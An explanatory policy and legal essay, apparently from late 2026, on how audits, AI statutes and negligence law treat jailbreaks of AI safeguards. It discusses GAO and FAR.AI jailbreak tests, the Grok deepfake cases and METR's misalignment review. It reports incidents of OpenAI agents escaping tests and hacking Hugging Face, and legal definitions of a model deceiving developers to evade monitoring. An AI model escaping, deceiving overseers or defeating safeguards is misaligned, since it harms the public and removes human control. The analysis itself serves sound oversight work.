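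The jailbreak comparison avoids two of the problems with measuring attack success, because a model almost certainly should refuse "overtly malicious" requests and the gap is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain. The American models withstood the technique, so DeepSeek could not blame a limit that every developer faces. However, the technique was well known and American developers may have trained specifically against it, so the models might compare differently against a new one. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so better refusals would not have stopped anyone willing to retrain a copy.

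CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and imposed the export controls on Fable 5. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that raised concerns about the centre's independence. Political pressure could influence which models the centre tests and which results it publishes, even though it would not make a measured success rate wrong. A comparison between countries' models therefore deserves more trust if outsiders can repeat it.

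### Auditing a company's process

GAO and UK AISI tested outcomes by trying to get forbidden material and reporting whether they succeeded. An auditor can instead check whether a company followed its own procedures. The best-known standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI.

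To certify a company, an outside auditor checks, among other things, that it has assessed the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assigned responsibility for them, carried out internal audits and corrected the problems it found. The company selects controls to address its risks and must justify omitting any that the standard lists. The standard does not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that a model must resist expert attacks, so a certified company's chatbot could fail GAO's test without the company breaching the standard.

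A jailbreak can still expose a fault that matters to a process auditor. Suppose a company requires staff to reproduce every reported jailbreak within two days and record what they did about it. If a report sat unread for a month, the company broke its procedure, even if the jailbreak was trivial. Staff may also follow every step and discover that they cannot fix a serious weakness without blocking thousands of legitimate users. The auditor would then find nothing wrong with the process, although users would be no safer. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and how informative they are will depend on whether the auditor examines compliance with procedures or the weaknesses that remain.

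### Rating companies from published evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines evidence about outcomes and processes in one set of grades. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies, partly through a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas and decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI (the index's name for the developer of Grok), DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

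None of the index's 37 indicators separately measures resistance to jailbreaks. The most closely related evidence is in two areas. "Current Harms" includes results from several published safety benchmarks and an indicator for how well a company protects its safeguards from removal by fine-tuning. "Risk Assessment" includes outside testing before release and bug bounties. "Current Harms" also covers watermarking, user privacy and military use, so a company could raise its grade there without making its models harder to jailbreak.

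The index gave both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C for Current Harms. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The index's experts could not have considered this result because they stopped collecting evidence on June 3, but it shows that models from companies with the same grade can differ greatly in robustness. The index is more useful for learning what a jailbreak test cannot show, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models and who inside the company can stop a release.

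### Reviewing the argument that a risk is acceptable

A reviewer can also assess whether a company has good grounds for believing that its remaining risk is low. On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published such a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

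METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

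METR was reviewing the risk that a model might pursue harmful aims without anyone asking it to. A jailbreak test could not have settled this, because a model that refused every malicious user could still pursue such aims on its own. A successful jailbreak would not have refuted METR's conclusion either, because that conclusion rested on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe on its own, and getting it to answer a forbidden question would not make it more capable. But such a conclusion has to be revisited for each more capable model, even if nobody jailbreaks it.

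Companies make similar arguments about misuse, where jailbreaks matter a great deal. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards would stop an attacker who completed one of them. It also says it used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

The argument about steps is weaker if the barriers don't fail independently. Suppose an attacker has to pass five barriers and has a 10% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the attacker passes all five once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). If the same trick defeats every barrier or none, the attacker succeeds once in 10. A universal jailbreak is that kind of trick, and the one UK AISI found for GPT-5.5 worked in multi-step tasks as well as on single questions. A reviewer of OpenAI's argument would therefore want to know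 how many steps an attacker can complete with one jailbreak, which a simple success rate does not measure.

### Control failure or residual risk

In auditing, a control is a measure meant to prevent or detect a particular problem, and residual risk is the risk that remains when the controls work as intended. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Some jailbreaks must therefore count as residual risk, because otherwise every company would fail every audit.

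GAO's general auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, describe four elements that a finding may need: criteria (what should have happened), a condition (what did happen), a cause and an effect. The covert tests established the condition, and the experts gave evidence about the possible effect. But there was no agreed criterion for how long a chatbot should resist a determined user. Outside testers also could not observe the cause directly, because they could not see how each company had configured its safeguards or what it already knew about the techniques.

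Auditors can take their criterion from the company's own claims. If a developer has stated that its classifiers block a category of biological requests, and a technique that has been public for months gets through in 10 minutes, an auditor can call this a control failure. The company specified what the control should do, the attack was within its scope, and routine testing would have found the problem. A new technique that takes specialists seven hours is easier to accept as residual risk, provided the company had anticipated such attacks and prepared to detect and fix them. If the company's monitoring then misses weeks of misuse through that technique, the monitoring has failed, even though the jailbreak itself was an accepted risk.

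GAO's results fall between these cases. The techniques were common and the investigators obtained whole plans, which suggests a control failure. But the information was already available elsewhere, and the safeguards did react before GAO got around them. Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any single protection can be defeated, so it layers its safeguards. Under that policy, one bypassed layer would be expected, but a user defeating all of them in an afternoon would be evidence that the layers did not work as a system. GAO could help the companies settle whether their controls failed by telling each of them which layers reacted, when, and what the investigator did next.

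A company that decides a risk is acceptable should record the decision before a jailbreak happens, including the size of the risk, the reason for accepting it and the name of the person who approved it. Otherwise it can claim after any failure that it had expected the risk all along. The decision also needs a limit. If a company accepts that experts may break its safeguards in about six hours, and a later test takes 20 minutes, the risk is no longer the one it accepted. The same is true once somebody publishes a technique that only a few testers had known.

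## What AI statutes require when safeguards fail

A company that records and accepts a risk can satisfy its auditors but still break the law, because a statute can set requirements that the company did not choose. Laws on AI impose three kinds of duty. A process duty requires a company to take certain steps, such as testing a model, documenting the results and reducing the risks it finds. A result duty requires the product to behave in a certain way. A reporting duty requires the company to report certain events to the authorities.

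A single jailbreak can be evidence that a company breached a process duty if the required steps would have exposed the weakness, but it is not itself a breach. One jailbreak would breach a result duty that tolerated no failures, but the laws below all tolerate some. A company breaches a reporting duty by failing to report, and most of these laws require a report only after serious harm.

| Law | Main requirement | What a single jailbreak is |
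|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate robustness in high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Evidence of a breach, once the rule applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Testing, mitigation and incident reports for the most powerful models | Possible evidence of poor testing or mitigation |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Adequate safeguards against specified sexual material | Evidence, if others can repeat it |
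| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | A published safety framework and incident reports | Usually neither a breach nor evidence of one |
| China's standard for generative AI | Refusal of at least 95% of sampled test questions | Neither |

### Robustness under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, scores credit or performs a safety function in a medical device. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance.

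This resembles a duty to achieve a result, but the word "appropriate" makes it depend on the circumstances. A successful attack is evidence that a system fell short, but the regulator still has to decide how much resistance was appropriate. The rule on third parties fits prompt injection better than jailbreaking. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is clearly an unauthorised third party. A recruiter who jailbreaks the screening tool is authorised to use it, so the provider could argue that only the general robustness requirement applies.

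Regulators cannot yet enforce Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Under the amendment, some systems that meet the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A regulator citing a jailbreak of such a system would probably have to argue that the system failed Article 15's robustness requirement instead.

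Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A provider that did no adversarial testing would breach Article 55, but OpenAI did not breach it merely because UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards.

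It is harder to say when a provider has reduced the risks enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives some guidance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The chapter doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that safeguards must last.

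Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, why its model meets them. It must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons could be such a reason. A signatory that knew of one and didn't update its report would probably have broken its commitment, but the jailbreak alone would not be a breach.

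According to the European Union's amending regulation, providers may rely on the code to help show that they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance. Providers can also comply by other means, so departing from the code is not automatically a breach of Article 55.

### The Commission's powers and its planned cases

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and require changes. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

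Under the EU AI Act, if the Commission's own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk without showing that anyone was careless. To impose a fine, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A jailbreak by the Commission's testers could therefore help justify an order to strengthen the safeguards, but a fine would also need evidence of what the provider knew and did.

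The first cases against OpenAI and Anthropic concern agents that escaped from tests, not users who jailbroke a chatbot. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that an inquiry into both companies was under way by October. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

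It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face attack arguably had none of these consequences. Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes.

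A provider could not easily use the testing exemption for a jailbreak of a chatbot that it already sells. But it would have to report the jailbreak only if it led to one of the listed harms. GAO's attack plans would not count, because nobody carried them out. If an attacker used a jailbroken model to cause irreversible damage to a power grid, the provider would have to report the incident no matter how good its safeguards had been.

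### Incident reports and published frameworks in the United States

Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI agents' escapes, so the main reporting duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
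- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A user's jailbreak would normally have to qualify as a catastrophic risk that materialised. The model must have contributed, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, which include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it through a cyberattack, the incident may therefore fall outside the definition,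 however much damage it causes.

In California, a developer may have to report a model's deception before anyone is hurt, but the state has no similar requirement for jailbreaks. Developers would not have had to report the jailbreaks by Amazon's researchers, UK AISI and GAO, because those jailbreaks harmed nobody.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours. Fischer and Presta write that these two laws define such an incident in essentially the same way as California's, and that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition.

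State officials investigating the Hugging Face incident have also turned to older laws. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes an August letter in which 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. These inquiries, like the Commission's, concern what OpenAI's agents did without anyone jailbreaking them.

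SB 53's other main requirement is that developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, judge whether their safeguards are adequate and use outside testers. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

A company writes part of the rule that binds it, because the law requires it to follow its own framework. Suppose the framework promises that outside red-teamers will attack the safeguards before every major release. The company breaks the law if it skips this step even once, but not if the red-teamers miss a jailbreak. A company could also commit itself to a result, for example by promising to take a model offline while it knows of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

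Precise promises are easier to break, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A $1 million penalty is also small for companies of this size, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for one just above the revenue threshold.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak could have been important evidence under that rule. The law that takes effect in January relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

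Illinois's annual audits are due to start in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the requirement in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access to a company's records could find that it had skipped a promised test. Without an audit, officials might learn of this only from an employee or after an incident.

### China's refusal test

China's technical requirements for generative AI services include a minimum refusal rate. A national standards committee issued the requirements in 2024, and they became the basis for a national standard in 2025. Providers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their service should refuse. In a test, the provider draws at least 300 of them at random, and the service must refuse at least 95%. A second bank contains questions that the service should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The requirements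 are a technical standard, not a statute, but regulators use them when deciding whether to register a public service.

On a test of 300 questions, a service can answer 15 that it should have refused and still pass, so a single jailbreak is not a breach. Because chance also affects the result, a service that would refuse only 93% of all suitable questions would still pass about one test in ten.

The refusal rate measures how a service handles plain questions, so a service could score 100% and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. The questions also cover political content that China forbids, so a high score partly reflects compliance with censorship rules. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals does prevent a chatbot from passing by refusing almost everything.

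### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. For other systems, including general chatbots, a regulator must establish that the system's design or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The regulator must also establish that the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse.

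A jailbreak that worked only once would not make the outcome reproducible. A widely known prompt that produced such images on most attempts probably would, and anyone could use it without modifying the system. The regulator would then have to assess the safeguards. The regulation's explanatory introduction gives examples, including refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and systems that detect abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A comparison like FAR.AI's would help show which attacks state-of-the-art safeguards can withstand.

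The text is somewhat unclear about how strong the safeguards must be. The binding article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but the introduction also allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The introduction can guide how a court interprets the article but cannot override it. A provider whose filter stops 95% of attempts might meet the introduction's standard but not the article's.

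Providers also have to respond to jailbreaks after launch. A company whose safeguards were adequate at launch could still be in breach if users later reported a reliable way around them and it took no reasonable corrective steps. What is reasonable depends partly on how the company released the system, so a regulator can expect less from the developer of an open-weight model. Someone who retrains such a model to remove its refusals has probably made a significant technical modification, which would make the original provider harder to blame.

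Before the EU adopted the ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) set out the case for protecting companies from liability for jailbreaks if they had appropriate safeguards and their systems did not explicitly facilitate the images the ban covers. The final rule provides part of this protection. A provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban merely because one user defeats them, but safeguards do not count as adequate if the provider ignored foreseeable jailbreaks.

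The ban also applies to deployers who use a system to produce this material, including those who get around its safeguards. The Act does not count people acting privately as deployers, so any liability for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home would come from other laws, such as criminal law.

ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. It reports that by June only eight member states had named the authorities that would enforce the ban. National delays matter less for the largest platforms, because the amended Act gives the Commission the power to supervise AI systems built into them.

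### Grok's sexualised images

Regulators' response in 2026 to Grok's images of undressed people shows how they assess failed safeguards, although the images did not mainly come from jailbreaks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users of the social network X had Grok undress people in photographs, including children, with simple text requests. It puts the number of child sexual abuse images on the platform at 23,000 or more. Because a plain request was enough, the companies could not blame the failure on skilled attackers. Regulators in Britain, the EU and Canada investigated, but by early December only the Canadian regulator had found the safeguards inadequate. Civil suits over Grok are also under way.

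In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation of X on January 12. Three days later it noted that X had introduced measures to stop Grok's account from creating intimate images, but kept the case open. Ofcom's powers covered the platform better than the model. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom determined in February that xAI, Grok's developer, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. It then announced that its researchers would use accounts they controlled to audit how X and Grok behaved in practice.

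Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists X's duties to carry out a suitable assessment of the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once aware of it. An illegal image on X is therefore not automatically a breach. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had not issued even a provisional finding against X.

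The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. It does not make clear who ran the tests or when. If the tests took place after X introduced its new measures, they would be strong evidence that those measures were weak, since users had given Grok the reason to refuse.

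The European Commission announced a separate case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026), the relevant duties are to assess systemic risks (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35).

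Vergnolle argues that X failed both to assess Grok's risks and to reduce them. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission agrees that X should have included Grok in its assessments, the omission would be a breach of process even if Grok had never produced an illegal image. The images matter more as evidence that X did too little to reduce the risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users.

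The European Commission had still reached no decision on Grok by early December, but its case against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram shows how it might reason. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta's assessment of the risk separately from its measures to reduce it. Those measures had to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission relied on signs that Meta had failed to learn from a risk that stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports, rather than treating each scam advertisement as a breach. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

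The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced on June 11 that X and xAI had launched Grok's image tool without proper safeguards and had violated the federal privacy law for private companies (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). At one point, users could create and share more than 6,000 sexualized deepfakes an hour, according to Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

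The commissioner also faulted the company's process. Pixel Envy's *No Privacy Impact Assessment Was Conducted of Grok Imagine Until After Launch* recounts that the company had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image generator but did not assess the new one before releasing it. Samra, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that companies may need to consider foreseeable misuse of an AI system as well as its intended use. That reasoning could extend to well-known jailbreaks, which developers can foresee as easily as plain requests.

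xAI later restricted the editing of images of real people and promised to monitor for abuse. The commissioner acknowledged these steps but did not accept them as an answer to the original failure. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the objection that the measures "should’ve been put in place at the outset". The commissioner had no power to enforce that view. The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI’s Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026) notes that the office cannot impose fines or compel a company to change its policies.

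## When a jailbreak counts as a breach of reasonable care

The Canadian commissioner objected that xAI should have had its measures in place from the outset, which is close to what a claimant must prove in a negligence case. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot and uses its answers in an attack, and an injured victim sues the developer. The jailbreak shows that the safeguards failed, but the victim must also prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it by doing less than a reasonable company would have done.

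### Whether the developer owed a duty

In American law, people and companies whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury or property damage generally owe a duty of reasonable care. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort (civil wrong) liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

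The extent of the duty is less clear when someone else misuses the model. Courts sometimes rule out a duty for a whole category of cases. For example, car dealers do not have to check that their customers hold driving licences. Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes be liable for misuse, which some in the AI industry deny, but he leaves open how much liability they should face. If a model taught a beginner to code so well that the beginner could break into a cryptocurrency wallet, he thinks the developer should not be liable merely for releasing a model that teaches so well. The case for a duty is stronger with a jailbreak, because a developer that trained its model to refuse a request evidently foresaw some risk in answering it.

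The kind of harm also matters, because negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a thief uses a jailbroken model to empty bank accounts, the account holders may have no claim in negligence, however weak the safeguards were. A person injured by a bomb built with a jailbroken model's help would not face this obstacle.

Ramakrishnan proposes closing part of this gap with a wider duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things, such as fraud, that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He argues that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that they are more closely connected to it than an ordinary seller is to a customer's crime, because they made the agent. He also cites a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an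 investment bank for negligently supervising an employee. The court emphasised that the employee's past behaviour had given the bank reason to expect trouble.

The proposal would cover jailbreaks better when the AI itself carries out the harmful act than when it helps a person do so. A jailbroken agent that defrauds a customer has done something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a chatbot only explains to a fraudster how to write a convincing letter, the fraudster commits the crime. Ramakrishnan opposes a general duty to avoid enabling other people's fraud, because anyone who teaches useful skills could then be sued.

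### The Hand test

Once there is a duty, the usual standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) distinguishes the reasonable person from the average one. Texting at the wheel is unreasonable even if the average driver sometimes does it. Similarly, a developer cannot prove reasonable care merely by showing that its safeguards were about as good as everyone else's.

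The best-known way to make this standard more precise comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. Under the Hand test, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ the probability of harm without it, P₁ the probability with it, and L the size of the harm. The comparison is marginal, meaning it concerns the effect of adding one particular precaution. A developer cannot justify omitting a cheap classifier by pointing to its total safety spending or the overall value of its model.

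Suppose a safeguard would cost $2 million a year and guard against a harm of $500 million. If it cuts the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.4%, it prevents an expected $3 million of harm a year (0.6% of $500 million), so leaving it out is careless. If it cuts the chance only to 0.8%, it prevents $1 million, which is less than it costs, so leaving it out is not careless. In both cases an attacker might jailbreak the model and cause the same $500 million of harm, but the developer's fault depends on how much the missing safeguard would have reduced the chance of that harm.

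The cost of a safeguard includes the cost of blocking harmless requests. If the safeguard in the first example also blocked three million harmless requests a year, at an average cost to users of 50 cents each, its total cost would rise to $3.5 million, and omitting it would be reasonable. Some blocked requests matter much more than this average. For example, Ramakrishnan writes that a developer might stop its model from answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine if it had to pay whenever someone misused the answer. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard scores models both for producing potentially harmful content and for refusing harmless requests. Comparisons like this can help a court judge whether a stricter safeguard would have made a model much less useful.

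The probabilities are very uncertain. It takes about a century, on average, to observe one event with a 1% yearly chance, and models change every few months. A jailbreak test measures how often attacks succeed, not how often they lead to injuries. To estimate the injury rate, an expert witness would have to estimate how many people will try, how many of them could use the answers, and how many would have succeeded without the model. In the first example, if the starting risk were 0.5% instead of 1% and the safeguard still removed 60% of it, the benefit would fall to $1.5 million and the omission would no longer be careless. If the starting risk were 2%, the benefit would be $6 million.

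The Hand test is therefore more useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about than for calculating an answer. Jurors may never see the formula. Under California's standard negligence instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The arithmetic is most convincing when the benefit of a precaution exceeds its cost so clearly that any plausible estimate gives the same result.

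Such cases are easier to imagine for catastrophic harms. Ramakrishnan compares three safety regimes for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage, with a 2% risk if the developer takes no precautions. The last two columns follow from his figures:

| Safety regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Extra expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
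| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step prevents far more harm than it costs, so under the Hand test only the comprehensive regime is reasonable. But the threat of a lawsuit may not make the developer adopt it. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer can lose at most the $5 billion it is worth. With the basic regime, it would spend $10 million and face an expected loss of $50 million (1% of $5 billion), for a total of $60 million. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, spending $50 million on that regime to avoid liability is slightly cheaper. If a court would accept only the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better financially to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives developers better incentives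 than liability without fault, but on these numbers negligence does so only when the required care is fairly cheap.

### Industry custom

Because the probabilities are hard to estimate, lawyers often compare a defendant with its competitors. If other companies use a safeguard, it must be technically possible and affordable, so a developer that omitted it would have to explain why. A developer that used the same safeguards as its competitors has some evidence that it took reasonable care.

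Custom is only evidence of reasonable care, however, as Hand explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. The owners argued that they had followed normal practice, since only one tug company supplied its boats with radios at the time. Hand held them responsible anyway because good receivers were cheap and easy to get, and he wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices.

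Even if every AI company released models without screening requests for help with biological weapons, a court could still find all of them careless. One company's use of a precaution can also be enough to show that the precaution was feasible, as with the tug company that supplied radios. But the court has to consider the precautions available when the defendant acted, so a classifier that a competitor invents in 2027 would be weak evidence of whether a release in 2026 was reasonable.

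### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, could help a court decide what safeguards were reasonable. Timm and colleagues built it from defences that several leading developers already use in their products. To meet it, a developer must deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that nobody can reliably use a known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks to get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

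The standard specifies attacks that a model should resist and lets the developer choose how. Timm and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's reasoning before it answers, detecting signs of danger in its activations, and filtering requests and answers with separate systems. They also recommend training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's, and testing it against combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones. These methods are known, so a developer that ignored them would struggle to argue that nobody could have done better.

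FAR.AI's comparison strengthens that argument, since two companies' models resisted the same attacks that repeatedly broke the models of two others. Competitors also had about a year before the test to adopt similar defences, because Anthropic had deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI had deployed several layers of safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July.

Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology that FAR.AI found with expert guidance fell from ten to zero. In the other four fields, the number stayed about the same or rose. The improvement in biology makes it difficult to argue that Grok's developer lacked the ability to strengthen its safeguards, although a method that works for biology may not transfer easily to cyberattacks.

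A developer could also have learned where its safeguards were weakest by running an inexpensive automated search before release, without hiring an expert attacker. On Grok and Gemini, random combinations of jailbreaks did best in nearly the same fields as the expert's did, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

But a standard that one research group wrote is not law, and failing it is not automatically a breach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls it a "shared floor", but the companies do not appear to have agreed to be bound by it. FAR.AI also published it after the tested models had come out, so their developers could not have consulted it before release. An expert witness could describe the standard to a court, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it.

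Falling short of the state of the art can also be reasonable. Timm and colleagues write that a company that fails their standard is certain to lack state-of-the-art security, but the legal standard is reasonable care, which depends on the burden of precautions and the risk. The Minimal Standard sets no limit on how many harmless requests a safeguard may block, so a company could meet it with filters that do users more harm than good. Timm and colleagues say that the strongest safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A smaller developer might understand the published method and still need months to make it work. That difficulty would be a better excuse for a model with modest abilities than for one that could help build a weapon, because a developer that is not ready to protect a dangerous model can delay its release.

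The leading companies' record is also a reason not to treat one serious jailbreak as proof of carelessness. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it helped the companies address. By that standard, both companies would have been careless in 2025, even though their defences produced strong results in 2026 and now serve as the benchmark.

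There are other possible benchmarks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the Resilience Gap as evidence for the risk assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. UK AISI has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, with a template of questions for developers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. A developer that failed FAR.AI's test could point to a better result on another test. The claimant's case would be strongest if the model did badly on several.

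### Warnings, response, skill and the developer's own assessment

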